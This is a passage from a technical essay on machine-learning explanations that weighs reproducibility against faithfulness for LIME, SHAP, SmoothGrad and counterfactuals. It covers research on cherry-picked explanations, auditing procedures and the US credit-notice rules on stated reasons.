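That rule assumes that the points scatter around the line by a fixed amount. But LIME's points lie exactly on the model's surface, as Visani and colleagues note, and miss the line only because the surface curves. Narrowing the kernel therefore leaves fewer points that count, but those points lie closer to a line. For a gently curved model and evenly spread points, a narrower kernel makes the slopes vary less with one feature, the same amount with two, and more with three or more. The one-feature curve is therefore a poor demonstration of the trade-off, and the index may have risen because of how it compares runs. The trade-off should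 still exist for medical or credit data, which have many features.

OptiLIME, the software that Visani and colleagues built, lets the user choose a target $\tilde R^2$ and searches for the width that maximises

$$l(k)=\begin{cases}R^2(k) & \text{if } R^2(k)\le\tilde R^2\\ 2\tilde R^2-R^2(k) & \text{if } R^2(k)>\tilde R^2\end{cases}$$

If the target is 0.9, an $R^2$ of 0.85 and an $R^2$ of 0.95 both score 0.85, and the score is highest when $R^2$ is 0.9. Because $R^2$ falls as the kernel widens, the width with the highest score is the widest that meets the target. In the example with the curve, the search tried 20 random widths and then 40 more chosen based on earlier results, and it settled near 0.3. The stability index still varied noticeably around that width. OptiLIME searches for a chosen level of fit, and the stability is whatever results at that width.

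The medical example used a model that predicts the 20-year risk of death from 79 features, with data on 14,407 people. With $R^2$ near 0.9, one more year of age added 3.56 points to a 65-year-old's predicted risk and 0.79 points to a 49-year-old's. The search produced a slightly wider kernel for the older person, so neighbourhood size may explain a little of the difference.

Widening the kernel somewhat can make a single run more accurate despite the worse fit. Suppose the variation between runs is 4 and the systematic error is 1, for a total error of 5. If a wider kernel reduces the variation to 1 and raises the systematic error to 2, the total falls to 3.

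The trade-off also depends on keeping the number of sampled points fixed. If the lender keeps a narrow kernel and samples four times as many points, the typical difference between runs halves without worsening the fit. OptiLIME's search already takes 60 runs of LIME. The same effort spent on one run with 60 times as many points would make the typical difference between runs nearly eight times smaller. With dozens of features, a narrow kernel may leave so few points nearby that even that many samples are not enough, and widening the kernel is then a reasonable compromise.

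### Smoothing the explanation

The next result is about robustness. A common way to explain an image classifier is to calculate the gradient of its output, which shows how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Gradients can differ sharply between two images that look the same. SmoothGrad reduces this by adding random noise $z$ to many copies of the input and averaging their gradients:

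$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\bigl[\nabla f(x+z)\bigr]$$

A larger $\sigma$ adds more noise and makes the result smoother. Tan and Tian (2023) proved in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's. If the model is not robust, blurring its output with a kernel gives strictly more robust explanations. They also proved that SmoothGrad explanations can become less faithful as they become more robust. Their tests on six explanation methods and four network architectures supported the theory.

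The loss comes from what SmoothGrad calculates. Averaging the gradients of noisy copies gives the same result as averaging the model's outputs over the noise and then taking the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\nabla f(x+z)\bigr]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[f(x+z)\bigr]$$

SmoothGrad is therefore an exact explanation of a blurred copy of the model. For example, the one-input model $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(10x)$ is a straight line with a small ripple. Its slope is 2 at $x=0$ but almost 0 at $x=0.31$. With $\sigma=0.2$, the smoothed slopes at these points are 1.14 and 0.86. The smoothed explanation is much more robust, but at $x=0.31$ it shows that the output responds to the input, although a tiny change there would have almost no effect.

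But the smoothed slope is worse only for some purposes. The table compares how well the two slopes at $x=0$ predict the effects of a small and a large change.

| Increase in $x$ from 0 | Actual change in output | Prediction from the exact slope | Prediction from the smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1.14 |

The exact slope correctly predicts the effect of the tiny change but is badly wrong about the large one, because the ripple soon reverses. This helps reconcile Tan and Tian's result with Yeh and colleagues' finding that moderate smoothing can improve both robustness and faithfulness. When Yeh and colleagues raised SmoothGrad's smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on images of handwritten digits, the explanations became steadily less sensitive to the input, while their infidelity first fell and then gradually rose. Infidelity measures the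 error in an explanation's predictions over a chosen range of changes, so some smoothing helps if the range is wide. A developer investigating why a barely visible change fools the model needs the exact slope, but the smoothed slope may be more useful to someone asking about a realistic change, such as a higher income.

The ripple may also be part of how the model decides. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) points out that a common type of image network has sharp transitions and sometimes relies on individual pixels. Methods such as Grad-CAM give smoother explanations by describing a simpler substitute for the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap" and propose a way to measure it.

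*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) is more favourable to smoothing. On images, its smoothing method slightly lowered some explanations' faithfulness scores on the usual measures but greatly raised scores on measures designed to reward robust features. On text, it improved an explanation method called LEMNA on the usual measures too. The paper suggests that the unsmoothed image explanations scored higher on the usual measures because they included fragile features or artefacts. But if the model relies on fragile features, a faithful explanation should include them.

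Smoothing can also make explanations more stable when the model is retrained, which is a separate benefit from robustness. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) proved an upper limit on how much explanations vary with the training data, and the limit falls as $\sigma$ grows. They also proved that the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed explanations is at most

$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

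where $m$ is the number of inputs and $\Lambda$ depends on the size of the network's weights. Upper limits alone do not prove that more smoothing always costs more, but the measured distances did grow with $\sigma$ on two sets of images.

To measure the benefit of smoothing, Ye and Farnia trained two networks on separate sets of 500,000 images and compared the 500 most important pixels in each network's explanation of the same image. Smoothing raised the average overlap from 0.061 to 0.122, where 1 means identical sets, or from roughly 57 shared pixels to roughly 109. Most of the pixels still differed, so smoothing made the explanations somewhat less faithful without making them stable.

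Ye and Farnia conclude that the right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a wrong prediction needs an explanation that is faithful to that particular network, while a scientist using networks to study a disease needs findings that still hold when the network is retrained. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) similarly argues that the balance between faithfulness and robustness should suit the task.

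### Making the model more robust

A robust model avoids this loss because its exact explanation is already robust and needs no smoothing. Without the ripple, the model in the example would be $f(x)=x$, with a slope of 1 everywhere. Tan and Tian therefore describe robust explanations of a robust model as free. Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern in practice with a digit classifier trained to resist inputs designed to fool it. Every explanation method they tried was both less sensitive and more faithful on this classifier than on an ordinary one.

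Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, train models so that small changes to the input do not alter the top $k$ of their $n$ features. Their training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}-\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}h(x,i,j)\Bigr]+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\|H(x)\|_2\bigr]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. In the second, $h(x,i,j)$ is the gap in importance between a top feature $i$ and another feature $j$, so training favours models whose top features are clearly more important than the rest. The third term penalises the curvature, $H$, because high curvature makes gradients change quickly. With this training, the top features became harder to manipulate and the models remained accurate.

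This approach need not make the explanation less faithful, but it requires training a new model, which may decide some cases differently even if it is equally accurate overall. The explanations can be both robust and faithful if the lender deploys the new model. If the lender keeps the old model for decisions and uses the new one only to explain them, it is again explaining a substitute for the model that made the decisions.

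### Retraining with overlapping features

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of features can have every desirable property when a model may be retrained. They consider *collinear* features, which are correlated and so carry some of the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its average absolute SHAP value. They define three properties:

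- A ranking is *faithful* to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

The proof assumes that, for any two collinear features $j$ and $k$, training can produce a model $f$ in which $j$ is more important and another model $f'$ in which $k$ is more important. It then takes four steps:

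1. Suppose that a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts either $j$ or $k$ first. Say it puts $j$ above $k$.
2. Because it is stable, it also puts $j$ above $k$ for $f'$.
3. But $k$ is more important in $f'$, so a faithful ranking has to put $k$ above $j$.
4. No ranking can do both, so no ranking has all three properties. If the ranking had put $k$ first, the same argument would apply to $f$.

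Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer. The proof covers overall importance, but the same steps work for the reasons behind a single decision if two possible models rank those reasons in opposite orders.

The worst case is a pair of interchangeable features. Each ranks higher in half of all retrained models, so two retrained models disagree about the features' order with probability $2\times\frac12\times\frac12=\frac12$, which makes the ranking no better than a coin flip. On a breast cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues observed a disagreement rate of 48%.

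Most correlated features are not interchangeable. The next table shows how often the order of two features reversed in simulations, depending on how strongly they were correlated and how much their true effects differed.

| Correlation | Equal effects | Difference of 0.2 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
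| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The general pattern makes sense, because a clear difference in effect is harder to detect when the features are nearly identical. The individual figures are less reliable, since a follow-up simulation in the same paper, also with a correlation of 0.90, produced no reversals for differences of 0.2 or 0.5.

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They estimate that the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at their threshold of 10% reversals, so they treat 68% as a lower bound. That is reasonable only if the survey wrongly flagged few stable datasets. They also describe the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changed, which would be a much stronger finding than instability somewhere in the ranking.

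A reversal matters more when the two features are further apart in importance within each model. For models that build decision trees one after another, Caraker and colleagues derive a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the favoured feature and the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation, which gives 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9. When they counted how often real trees used each feature, the ratio at that correlation was only 1.3 for trees three levels deep and 2.0 for trees with a single split. At 1.3, the two features are nearly tied, so a reversal matters little.

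### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose to give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains $M$ models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance across them and reports interchangeable features as tied. The averages of two such features will rarely be exactly equal, so the method also needs a test for a tie:

$$Z_{jk}=\frac{|\bar\varphi_j-\bar\varphi_k|}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt{M}}$$

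Here $\bar\varphi_j$ and $\bar\varphi_k$ are the two averages, and $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation across the models of the difference between the features. The method reports a tie if $Z_{jk}$ is below 1.96. With 25 models, an average difference of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05, $Z_{jk}$ is 1, so the features are tied.

In simulations with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the rate of reversals from 16–19% to 3–4%. That is still above the rate of less than 1% stated in the paper's summary for 25 or more models. Pairs close in importance need many more models. Keeping reversals to 5% takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in importance and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across models. For the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, which gives about 120 models. With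 25 models, that pair still reversed 29.8% of the time.

The average can also fail to describe the model that made the decision. Suppose features A and B carry the same information and a lender uses Lasso, a linear method that keeps only one of two such features. Of 25 models, 13 keep A and 12 keep B.

| | Importance of A | Importance of B | Importance of C | Most important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
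| Each of the 13 models that keep A | 10 | 0 | 6 | A |
| Each of the 12 models that keep B | 0 | 10 | 6 | B |
| Average of all 25 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6 | C |

The averaged ranking puts C first, although C comes second in every model. Treating A and B as one reason works better here. The pair scores 10 and ranks above C in every model, so the list is both stable and faithful, though it does not show which of the two features the deployed model used.

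### What the impossibility leaves possible

A lender can give stable and faithful explanations of one deployed model despite the theorem. Stability, as Caraker and colleagues use the term, requires a single ranking to suit every model that training could have produced. But a lender that has chosen its model can rank the features by that model's exact attributions. That ranking is faithful, and it stays the same on every rerun until the lender changes the model. Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining a particular model from explaining what a type of model tends to learn, and they recommend averaging for the second purpose. For debugging a deployed model, they suggest reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

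The conflict returns when the lender retrains, but it still has options. Caraker and colleagues say their result does not apply if the features are uncorrelated, training always produces the same model, or the training method has a built-in preference among features. A lender can impose such a preference by dropping one of two near-duplicates before training. The new model may be slightly less accurate, but an exact explanation of it is no less faithful, and retraining can no longer swap the two features. If the lender keeps both, it can explain the current model faithfully and tell applicants that the order of the two reasons may change after retraining.

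### Improving both properties at once

Much of the variation in current explanations comes from too little sampling. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that more samples can also make explanations more robust to small changes in the input. It compared the explanation of each input with those of ten slightly altered neighbours, using SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous data. On all three datasets, the largest difference approached zero on average as the methods sampled more noisy copies of each input. For SmoothGrad, about 200 copies were enough. Most of the apparent sensitivity with fewer copies was therefore sampling noise. Drawing more copies removes this noise without smoothing the model any further, so it doesn't make the explanation less faithful.

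A better estimator can have the same effect with little extra computation. Software that estimates Shapley values from random feature orders can pair each order with its reverse. In the hypothetical loan model, income comes after savings in exactly one order of each pair, so a single pair gives the exact values. With 100 unpaired orders, the list was wrong about 13% of the time. Pairing gives exact values for any model in which features interact at most two at a time. For tree models of any complexity, exact algorithms such as TreeSHAP remove the sampling error.

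The cost of stability therefore depends on both what causes the variation and how the lender or developer removes it.

| Cause of variation | Remedy | Cost in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Too few random samples | Draw more, pair them or calculate exactly | None, and accuracy improves |
| Too few random samples | Fix the seed | None on average, but the error of one run becomes permanent |
| Too few points near the input in LIME | Widen the neighbourhood | The linear function fits the model less well |
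| Random choice of background records | Use many more records, or all of them | None, and accuracy improves |
| Random choice of background records | Always use one reference record | The explanation answers a narrower question |
| Order of addition on the hardware | Use batch-invariant computation | None |
| Random choice of words in a rationale | Use greedy decoding | Unclear, because the repeated reasons may be true or false |
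| A model that reacts sharply to small input changes | Smooth the explanation | Sharp reactions disappear, though predictions of larger changes may improve |
| A model that reacts sharply to small input changes | Train and deploy a more robust model | None for the new model, which may decide some cases differently |
| Retraining with correlated features | Average over many models | The average may not describe the deployed model |
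| Retraining with correlated features | Report the correlated features as one reason | None, but the reason is less specific |

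## Whether a repeatable explanation can hide an unfaithful one

An unfaithful explanation can pass a reproducibility test in four ways. The method may be stable because it measures something other than what it is meant to explain, or because it hardly depends on the model at all. The lender may also have kept one random result and ignored others that differed, or chosen the settings that gave a convenient list.

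### Stable answers to a different question

SHAP's explanations can vary because its background records are chosen at random. One remedy is to use K-Means, which sorts the training records into groups and keeps one average record per group. The software rounds each value in an average record to the nearest value that occurs in the data, but the record as a whole may not describe any real person.

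Hwang and colleagues found that replacing 100 random records with 100 K-Means averages greatly reduced the variation between runs. They then compared the explanations with a reference that used all 36,000 training records of Give Me Some Credit. For a decision tree, the top three differed from the reference in 89% of the explanations that used K-Means, 6% of those that used random records and 16% of those that used *compress then explain*. Across the five kinds of model, the K-Means figure ranged from 78% to 90%.

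The decision tree had little instability to remove. If 6% of the lists built from random records differ from the reference, two such lists can differ from each other at most about 12% of the time. K-Means could remove at most that much disagreement, but it gave most borrowers a list that differs from the full-data one.

The averages mislead because a model's output for an average applicant is not the same as its average output across applicants. Suppose a denial score rises by 4 if income is below $30,000 and by 3 if the credit file is short. Of ten past applicants, four earn $20,000, six earn $50,000 and none has a short file. A new applicant has both a low income and a short file. With all ten records as background, the explanation attributes 2.4 points to low income and 3 to the short file. The average income is $38,000, which rounds to $50,000, the nearest income in the records. The single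 average record therefore has neither problem, and low income gets the full 4 points. This changes the main reason from the short file to low income, and every rerun will repeat the change.

Hwang and colleagues caution that such explanations may be correct answers to a different question, as with a single reference applicant. But the lender would then have to tell applicants that it had compared them with artificial averages, which would be hard to justify. For the neural networks, part of the gap may also have arisen because the model's output differed slightly between some of the sampled runs and the reference runs. This did not happen with the decision tree.

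DLIME, Zafar and Khan's version of LIME, also gains stability by changing the evidence it uses. It groups the training records into clusters by repeatedly merging the closest ones, then fits a linear function to the records in the cluster containing the patient's nearest neighbor. None of this is random, so ten runs for one patient gave identical explanations on each of three medical datasets. With ordinary LIME, the average Jaccard distance between runs ranged from 9% to 58%.

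Each dataset had only two clusters, so a patient's neighbourhood could include half of the records or more. The hepatitis data had 20 features but only 80 usable patients, 64 of them for training, so at least one cluster had 32 patients or fewer, whereas LIME used 5,000 altered inputs. A linear function fitted to so few records can match the model closely for those patients and still describe it badly for anyone else. Zafar and Khan tested whether the explanations repeated but not how well the function fitted the model.

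In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) measured stability and fit on eight datasets. They compared LIME's usual linear function with a neural decision tree, which replaces a decision tree's sharp splits with gradual ones. Stability is the average cosine similarity between explanations from different random samples, and fit is the $R^2$ near the input. The table shows results for four of the datasets.

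| Dataset | Linear function: stability | Linear function: fit | Neural tree: stability | Neural tree: fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.886 | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.990 | 0.713 |
| California Housing | 0.999 | 0.297 | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| Digits | 0.980 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 0.577 |

The linear function was equally stable on Diabetes and California Housing, but it fitted the model well only on Diabetes. An auditor who saw only the stability scores could not have told the two cases apart. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that near-perfect stability often comes from inflexibility. A linear function cannot follow the model's curves, so fitting it to different points gives much the same result. More flexibility does not always improve the fit, since the neural tree fitted worse than the linear function on Ames Housing. Cosine similarity, like Euclidean distance,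 also barely changes when two similar reasons swap places.

### Explanations that hardly depend on the model

A repeatable explanation can even be unrelated to the model. Zafar and Khan write that DLIME uses the model's predictions for the records in the cluster, but their pseudocode fits the linear function to the distances between those records and the patient, and never runs the model. This is probably a slip in the write-up. Still, a program that followed the pseudocode would pass their stability test perfectly while giving the same explanations for every model.

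A 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a test for this kind of failure. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. The researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and recalculated the map. A map that describes what the network learned should change when the network loses that learning. Some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced much the same maps after the upper layers had been randomized. These maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Guided Backpropagation uses no randomness, so rerunning it would not have revealed the problem.

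In 2021, Yona and Greenfeld argued that some of these results may have come from the choice of tasks rather than from the saliency methods. Binder and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the strongest signals in the lower layers tend to remain strong after the upper layers are randomized, so even a good map should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative maps can score very well on the test, because a method that outputs random noise, for example, produces a completely different map when the weights change. The test is therefore useful for finding methods to investigate, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

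### One result out of many

Fixing a seed can hide variation as well as remove it. The hypothetical lender that used one random order, for example, sent out the same wrong list every time. Greedy decoding can do the same to a language model's stated reasons. Suppose a model asked to explain a refusal starts with "Income" 40% of the time, "Savings" 35% of the time and "Insufficient savings" 25% of the time. With greedy decoding, the model would cite income every time, although 60% of sampled explanations would cite savings.

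Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that identical output should not be the default goal for language models. They are responding to Thinking Machines Lab, which treats varying output as a fault to fix. They distinguish three goals:

- *Bitwise determinism* means that the same prompt always produces exactly the same output.
- *Distributional reproducibility* means that single outputs may differ, but each possible output appears about equally often whenever someone repeats the sampling.
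- *Semantic stability* means that the wording may change but the meaning or the outcome of the task does not.

If the lender's model cites savings as the reason in about 60 of every 100 sampled explanations, it has distributional reproducibility but not semantic stability, because the stated reason changes. Greedy decoding on a batch-invariant server would make its output bitwise deterministic, but the applicant would never learn how often the sampled explanations cite savings.

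Joshi and colleagues focus mainly on safety tests and report that deterministic runs underestimate rare but dangerous outputs. Deterministic runs can miss rare reasons in the same way. If a model mentions the applicant's postcode in 5% of sampled explanations, an auditor who draws 59 samples has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the greedy explanation doesn't mention the postcode, greedy reruns will never reveal it.

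This is a good argument against judging a model by one greedy run, but a weaker one against bitwise determinism. With SGLang's seeded sampling, an auditor can collect 100 varied explanations and later reproduce each one exactly. Joshi and colleagues themselves call bitwise determinism valuable for debugging and some audits.

### A provider that chooses the explanation

Lenders can also choose which explanation to report. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines how far an outside auditor can detect this. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as "if you had earned €10,000 more, you would have been accepted". Many changes can usually reverse the same decision, so the lender needs a rule for choosing one.

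Hinns and colleagues define the set of available explanations for an applicant $x$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(x)=\{A_f(x)\mid f\in\mathcal{F},\ A\in\mathcal{A}\}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains the models the provider considered and $\mathcal{A}$ the explanation methods. Each seed of a random method counts as a separate method. A rule chosen in advance ranks the explanations in the set, for example by how few features they change. The provider has cherry-picked if it reports any explanation other than the one ranked first.

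In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. One explanation is that she would have been accepted as a man earning €28,000. Another is that she would have been accepted at 31 with €26,000 and a permanent job. If the rule is to change as few features as possible, the lender has to report the first, which changes two features instead of three. If the rule is to minimise the total distance between the real and the altered applicant, it has to report the second, which has a slightly smaller distance (1.025 against 1.044). Both rules are reasonable, so a lender that wants to hide its use of gender can look at the explanations, choose the second and then announce the distance rule. An auditor who reruns the announced procedure will get exactly the same explanation.

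Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect a provider that secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. The provider explained a model's predictions about people in US census data using DiCE, a program that swaps in other people's values at random until the prediction changes. The auditor's ability to detect the avoidance depended on how much the provider disclosed.

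An auditor with full access has the stated model, method, seeds and rule. Checking the first ten people was enough to expose the provider's false claim that it reported the closest of ten candidates. The same check found no problem when the provider claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes, because many candidates tied. An audit of 100 people found a better candidate in eight cases. At that rate, an auditor who picked ten people at random would miss every such case about 43% of the time, and would need to check 36 people for a 95% chance of finding one.

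An auditor with partial access lacks, for example, the seeds or the model. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with 50 model seeds and 50 explanation seeds, each with and without the ban on sensitive features, and averaged the number of changed features over 500 people. If the ban had no effect, the restricted run should need fewer changes in about half of the 100 pairs, but it did so in only 25. The effect is visible over many pairs, but an auditor who sees one run cannot tell whether a high number of changes comes from a ban or from the seed.

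Unfaithful explanations are nearly impossible to detect from the explanations alone, because some combination of model and method could have produced almost any of them. Hinns and colleagues describe one exception. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear model, but its explanations tell some women to earn more than €50,000 and some men to earn less. In a linear model, higher income cannot raise one group's scores and lower the other's, so the claim must be false.

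These experiments use mainly one dataset and a method that searches loosely, which gives the provider unusual freedom to choose an explanation. But a lender can also hide a feature when using exact SHAP values, by choosing a reference applicant who shares it. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers declare their seeds in advance or combine results from several, and disclose every setting, including how much computation they used. Even then, an auditor can confirm that an explanation follows the declared procedure, but not that the provider never tried another.

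### The argument from reproducibility to faithfulness

A defender of reproducibility can reply that all these failures are easier to find when the explanation is repeatable. A repeatable explanation is a definite claim that someone can test and refute. If a method gives different reasons on every run, its developer can dismiss a failed test as one bad draw. The weight-randomisation test also needs a repeatable method, since a map that changes on every run would change after randomisation even if it had nothing to do with the weights. In the experiments by Hinns and colleagues, the auditor did best with seeds that allowed an exact rerun. Once someone has found a constant error, a developer can correct it, as with a scale that always reads two kilograms too high.

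*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* goes further and treats robust, reproducible interpretations as a route to faithful ones. It uses "reproducible" broadly, to mean that an interpretation holds across reruns and on unfamiliar inputs. The idea is that findings that survive so many changes probably reflect something in the model. In its example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male, and researchers find a neuron that is active whenever this happens. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either doctors or men. It would show that the model infers gender from profession only if it represents doctors. A sentence about a man who is not a doctor would distinguish the two, so an interpretation that also holds for such sentences is better supported.

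The paper also concedes that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient. Both readings of the neuron can be reproducible, but they predict different behaviour in new cases, and those predictions can be used to decide between them. The paper therefore argues that interpretations should also be falsifiable and predictive. It rates four families of methods and finds that none meets all three standards.

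*XAI-Refine*, the system for explaining models that predict age from brain data, provides some evidence for the argument. It tested claims that a stronger connection between two brain regions raises or lowers the predicted age. The prediction moved in the claimed direction 61% of the time for claims from a single training run and 77% of the time for claims from several runs combined. With further filtering for reproducibility and faithfulness, the figure reached 85%, but the final, improved model also scored 85%, so part of the last gain may come from the model rather than the filter.

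The defender is right that reproducibility makes explanations easier to test, but someone still has to test them. An applicant who receives the same false reason twice is no better informed unless someone with access to the model checks it. Testing also does not require the same output under every random seed, since an auditor can test a stored explanation.

### When agreement between runs is evidence

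Agreement between reruns is evidence of faithfulness only if an unfaithful explanation would probably have changed. Suppose half of a method's explanations are unfaithful, and the faithful ones repeat on 95% of reruns. If the unfaithful ones come from sampling error and repeat only 20% of the time, an explanation that repeats has an 83% chance of being faithful. If they come from a poor choice of background data, they may also repeat 95% of the time. An explanation that repeats then still has a 50% chance of being faithful, so the rerun provides no evidence of faithfulness.

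What agreement can rule out therefore depends on what the auditor changes between runs.

| What changes | What agreement helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with the same seed | A forged or altered explanation | Every error in the method |
| The seed | Sampling error | Errors that all runs share |
| The background records | Reliance on a few unusual records | A poor way of handling absent features |
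| The explanation method | Faults of one method | Faults that the methods share |

Comparing the K-Means explanations with the full training data showed that they were unfaithful. Rerunning them with new seeds would not have shown this, because all the runs used much the same averages. If the model's weights are scrambled, however, an explanation that stays the same is suspect.

### A test of both properties

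*XAI-Refine* scores reproducibility and faithfulness separately and keeps an explanation only if it passes a minimum on each. Its reproducibility score is the lowest of three numbers:

$$\rho=\min\{\rho_{\text{support}},\ \rho_{\text{coverage}},\ \rho_{\text{stability}}\}$$

Coverage is the share of runs in which the software could evaluate the claim, support is the share of those runs that agree with it, and stability measures how closely the numbers match. If the software can evaluate a claim in four of five runs and three of those four agree with it, coverage is 0.80 and support is 0.75, so $\rho$ is at most 0.75. The check for faithfulness depends on the kind of claim and may involve changing the input, randomising the model or comparing the claim directly with the model's outputs.

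The researchers also applied two related measures, confirmation and faithfulness, to other models of the same brain data. Confirmation is the share of claimed connections that were important again, and in the same direction, in people whose data they had held back. To measure faithfulness, they raised and lowered each connection's value by 0.02 and checked whether the predicted age moved as claimed.

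| Model | Confirmation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic Net, a linear model | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| BioBGT, a neural network | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 1.00 | 0.13 |

XGBoost's explanations were perfectly reproducible by this measure but scored very poorly on faithfulness, while BioBGT's were the reverse. But the faithfulness test may be unfair to tree models, whose output changes in steps. If the predicted age had always moved, even random guesses about its direction would have been right about half the time. XGBoost's score of 0.13 therefore suggests that changing an input by 0.02 often had no effect. A larger, realistic change would test tree models better.

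*XAI-Refine* retrains the model between runs, so its scores measure stability under retraining. A lender that wants to check the explanations of one deployed model could adapt the approach as follows:

1. Before explaining any decision, record the model version, explanation method, background data, seeds and pass marks.
2. Pick a random sample of refusals and rerun each explanation with new seeds and, if the method draws them at random, new background records. Count how often the reported reasons stay the same.
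3. Compare the same explanations with exact values, or with values from the full background data.
4. Replace each reported reason with realistic values from other applicants, alone and in pairs, and check whether the model's score changes as the explanation implies. Do the same with some features that the explanation leaves out.
5. Scramble the model's weights, or train it on shuffled outcomes, and check that the explanations change.

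Step 2 measures reproducibility, and the other checks are meant to detect errors that reruns cannot reveal. The lender should require a pass on each property instead of averaging the scores. XGBoost scored 1.00 for reproducibility and 0.13 for faithfulness, an average of 0.56, so a pass mark of 0.5 for the average would accept explanations that failed the faithfulness test almost every time.

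## What the law asks of stated reasons

A lender has good practical reasons to test its explanations for both reproducibility and faithfulness, but the law requires less. Rules about stated reasons can require that a rerun give the same reasons, that similar cases get similar reasons, that the reasons be accurate, or that someone keep a record of them. The main rules that apply to AI decisions focus on accuracy and records.

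| Rules | Same reasons on a rerun | Like reasons for like cases | Accurate reasons | A record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Not mentioned | Only a ban on discrimination | Required | Required, usually for 25 months |
| EU data protection law | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required | A general duty to be able to show compliance |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Implied | A separate duty to keep system logs |
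| Administrative law | Not mentioned | Departures need an explanation | Required | Courts review the reasons given at the time |
| Guidance on banks' models | Covers the model's results, not explanations | Not mentioned | Banks should test models and state their limits | Detailed documentation |

### Credit refusals in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate and requires them to give refused applicants specific reasons. Regulation B sets out the details, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for it, publishes an official interpretation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system led to the refusal, the creditor may name only factors that the system scored, and must include every factor that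 was a principal reason. The creditor must name the real factor even if the applicant will not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car.

The creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The interpretation also does not require the creditor to state the size of each factor's contribution or to list the reasons in any particular order. Much of the variation between SHAP runs changes only the numbers or the order, not the factors named, so it has no legal significance.

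The interpretation does not set a number of reasons, although it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The hypothetical lender therefore chose its own limit of two. If the lender named low income, low savings and the short credit file, every run would give the same list and the notice would omit nothing. Naming every reason would not work for Alice, whose two lists contain six different reasons between them.

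Creditors can also choose how to select the reasons, and the interpretation describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. One finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose a lender that gives two reasons applies both methods to the same person.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
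|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 (12 more) | 35 (15 more) |
| Savings | 10 | 15 (5 more) | 28 (18 more) |
| Credit history | 15 | 24 (9 more) | 27 (12 more) |

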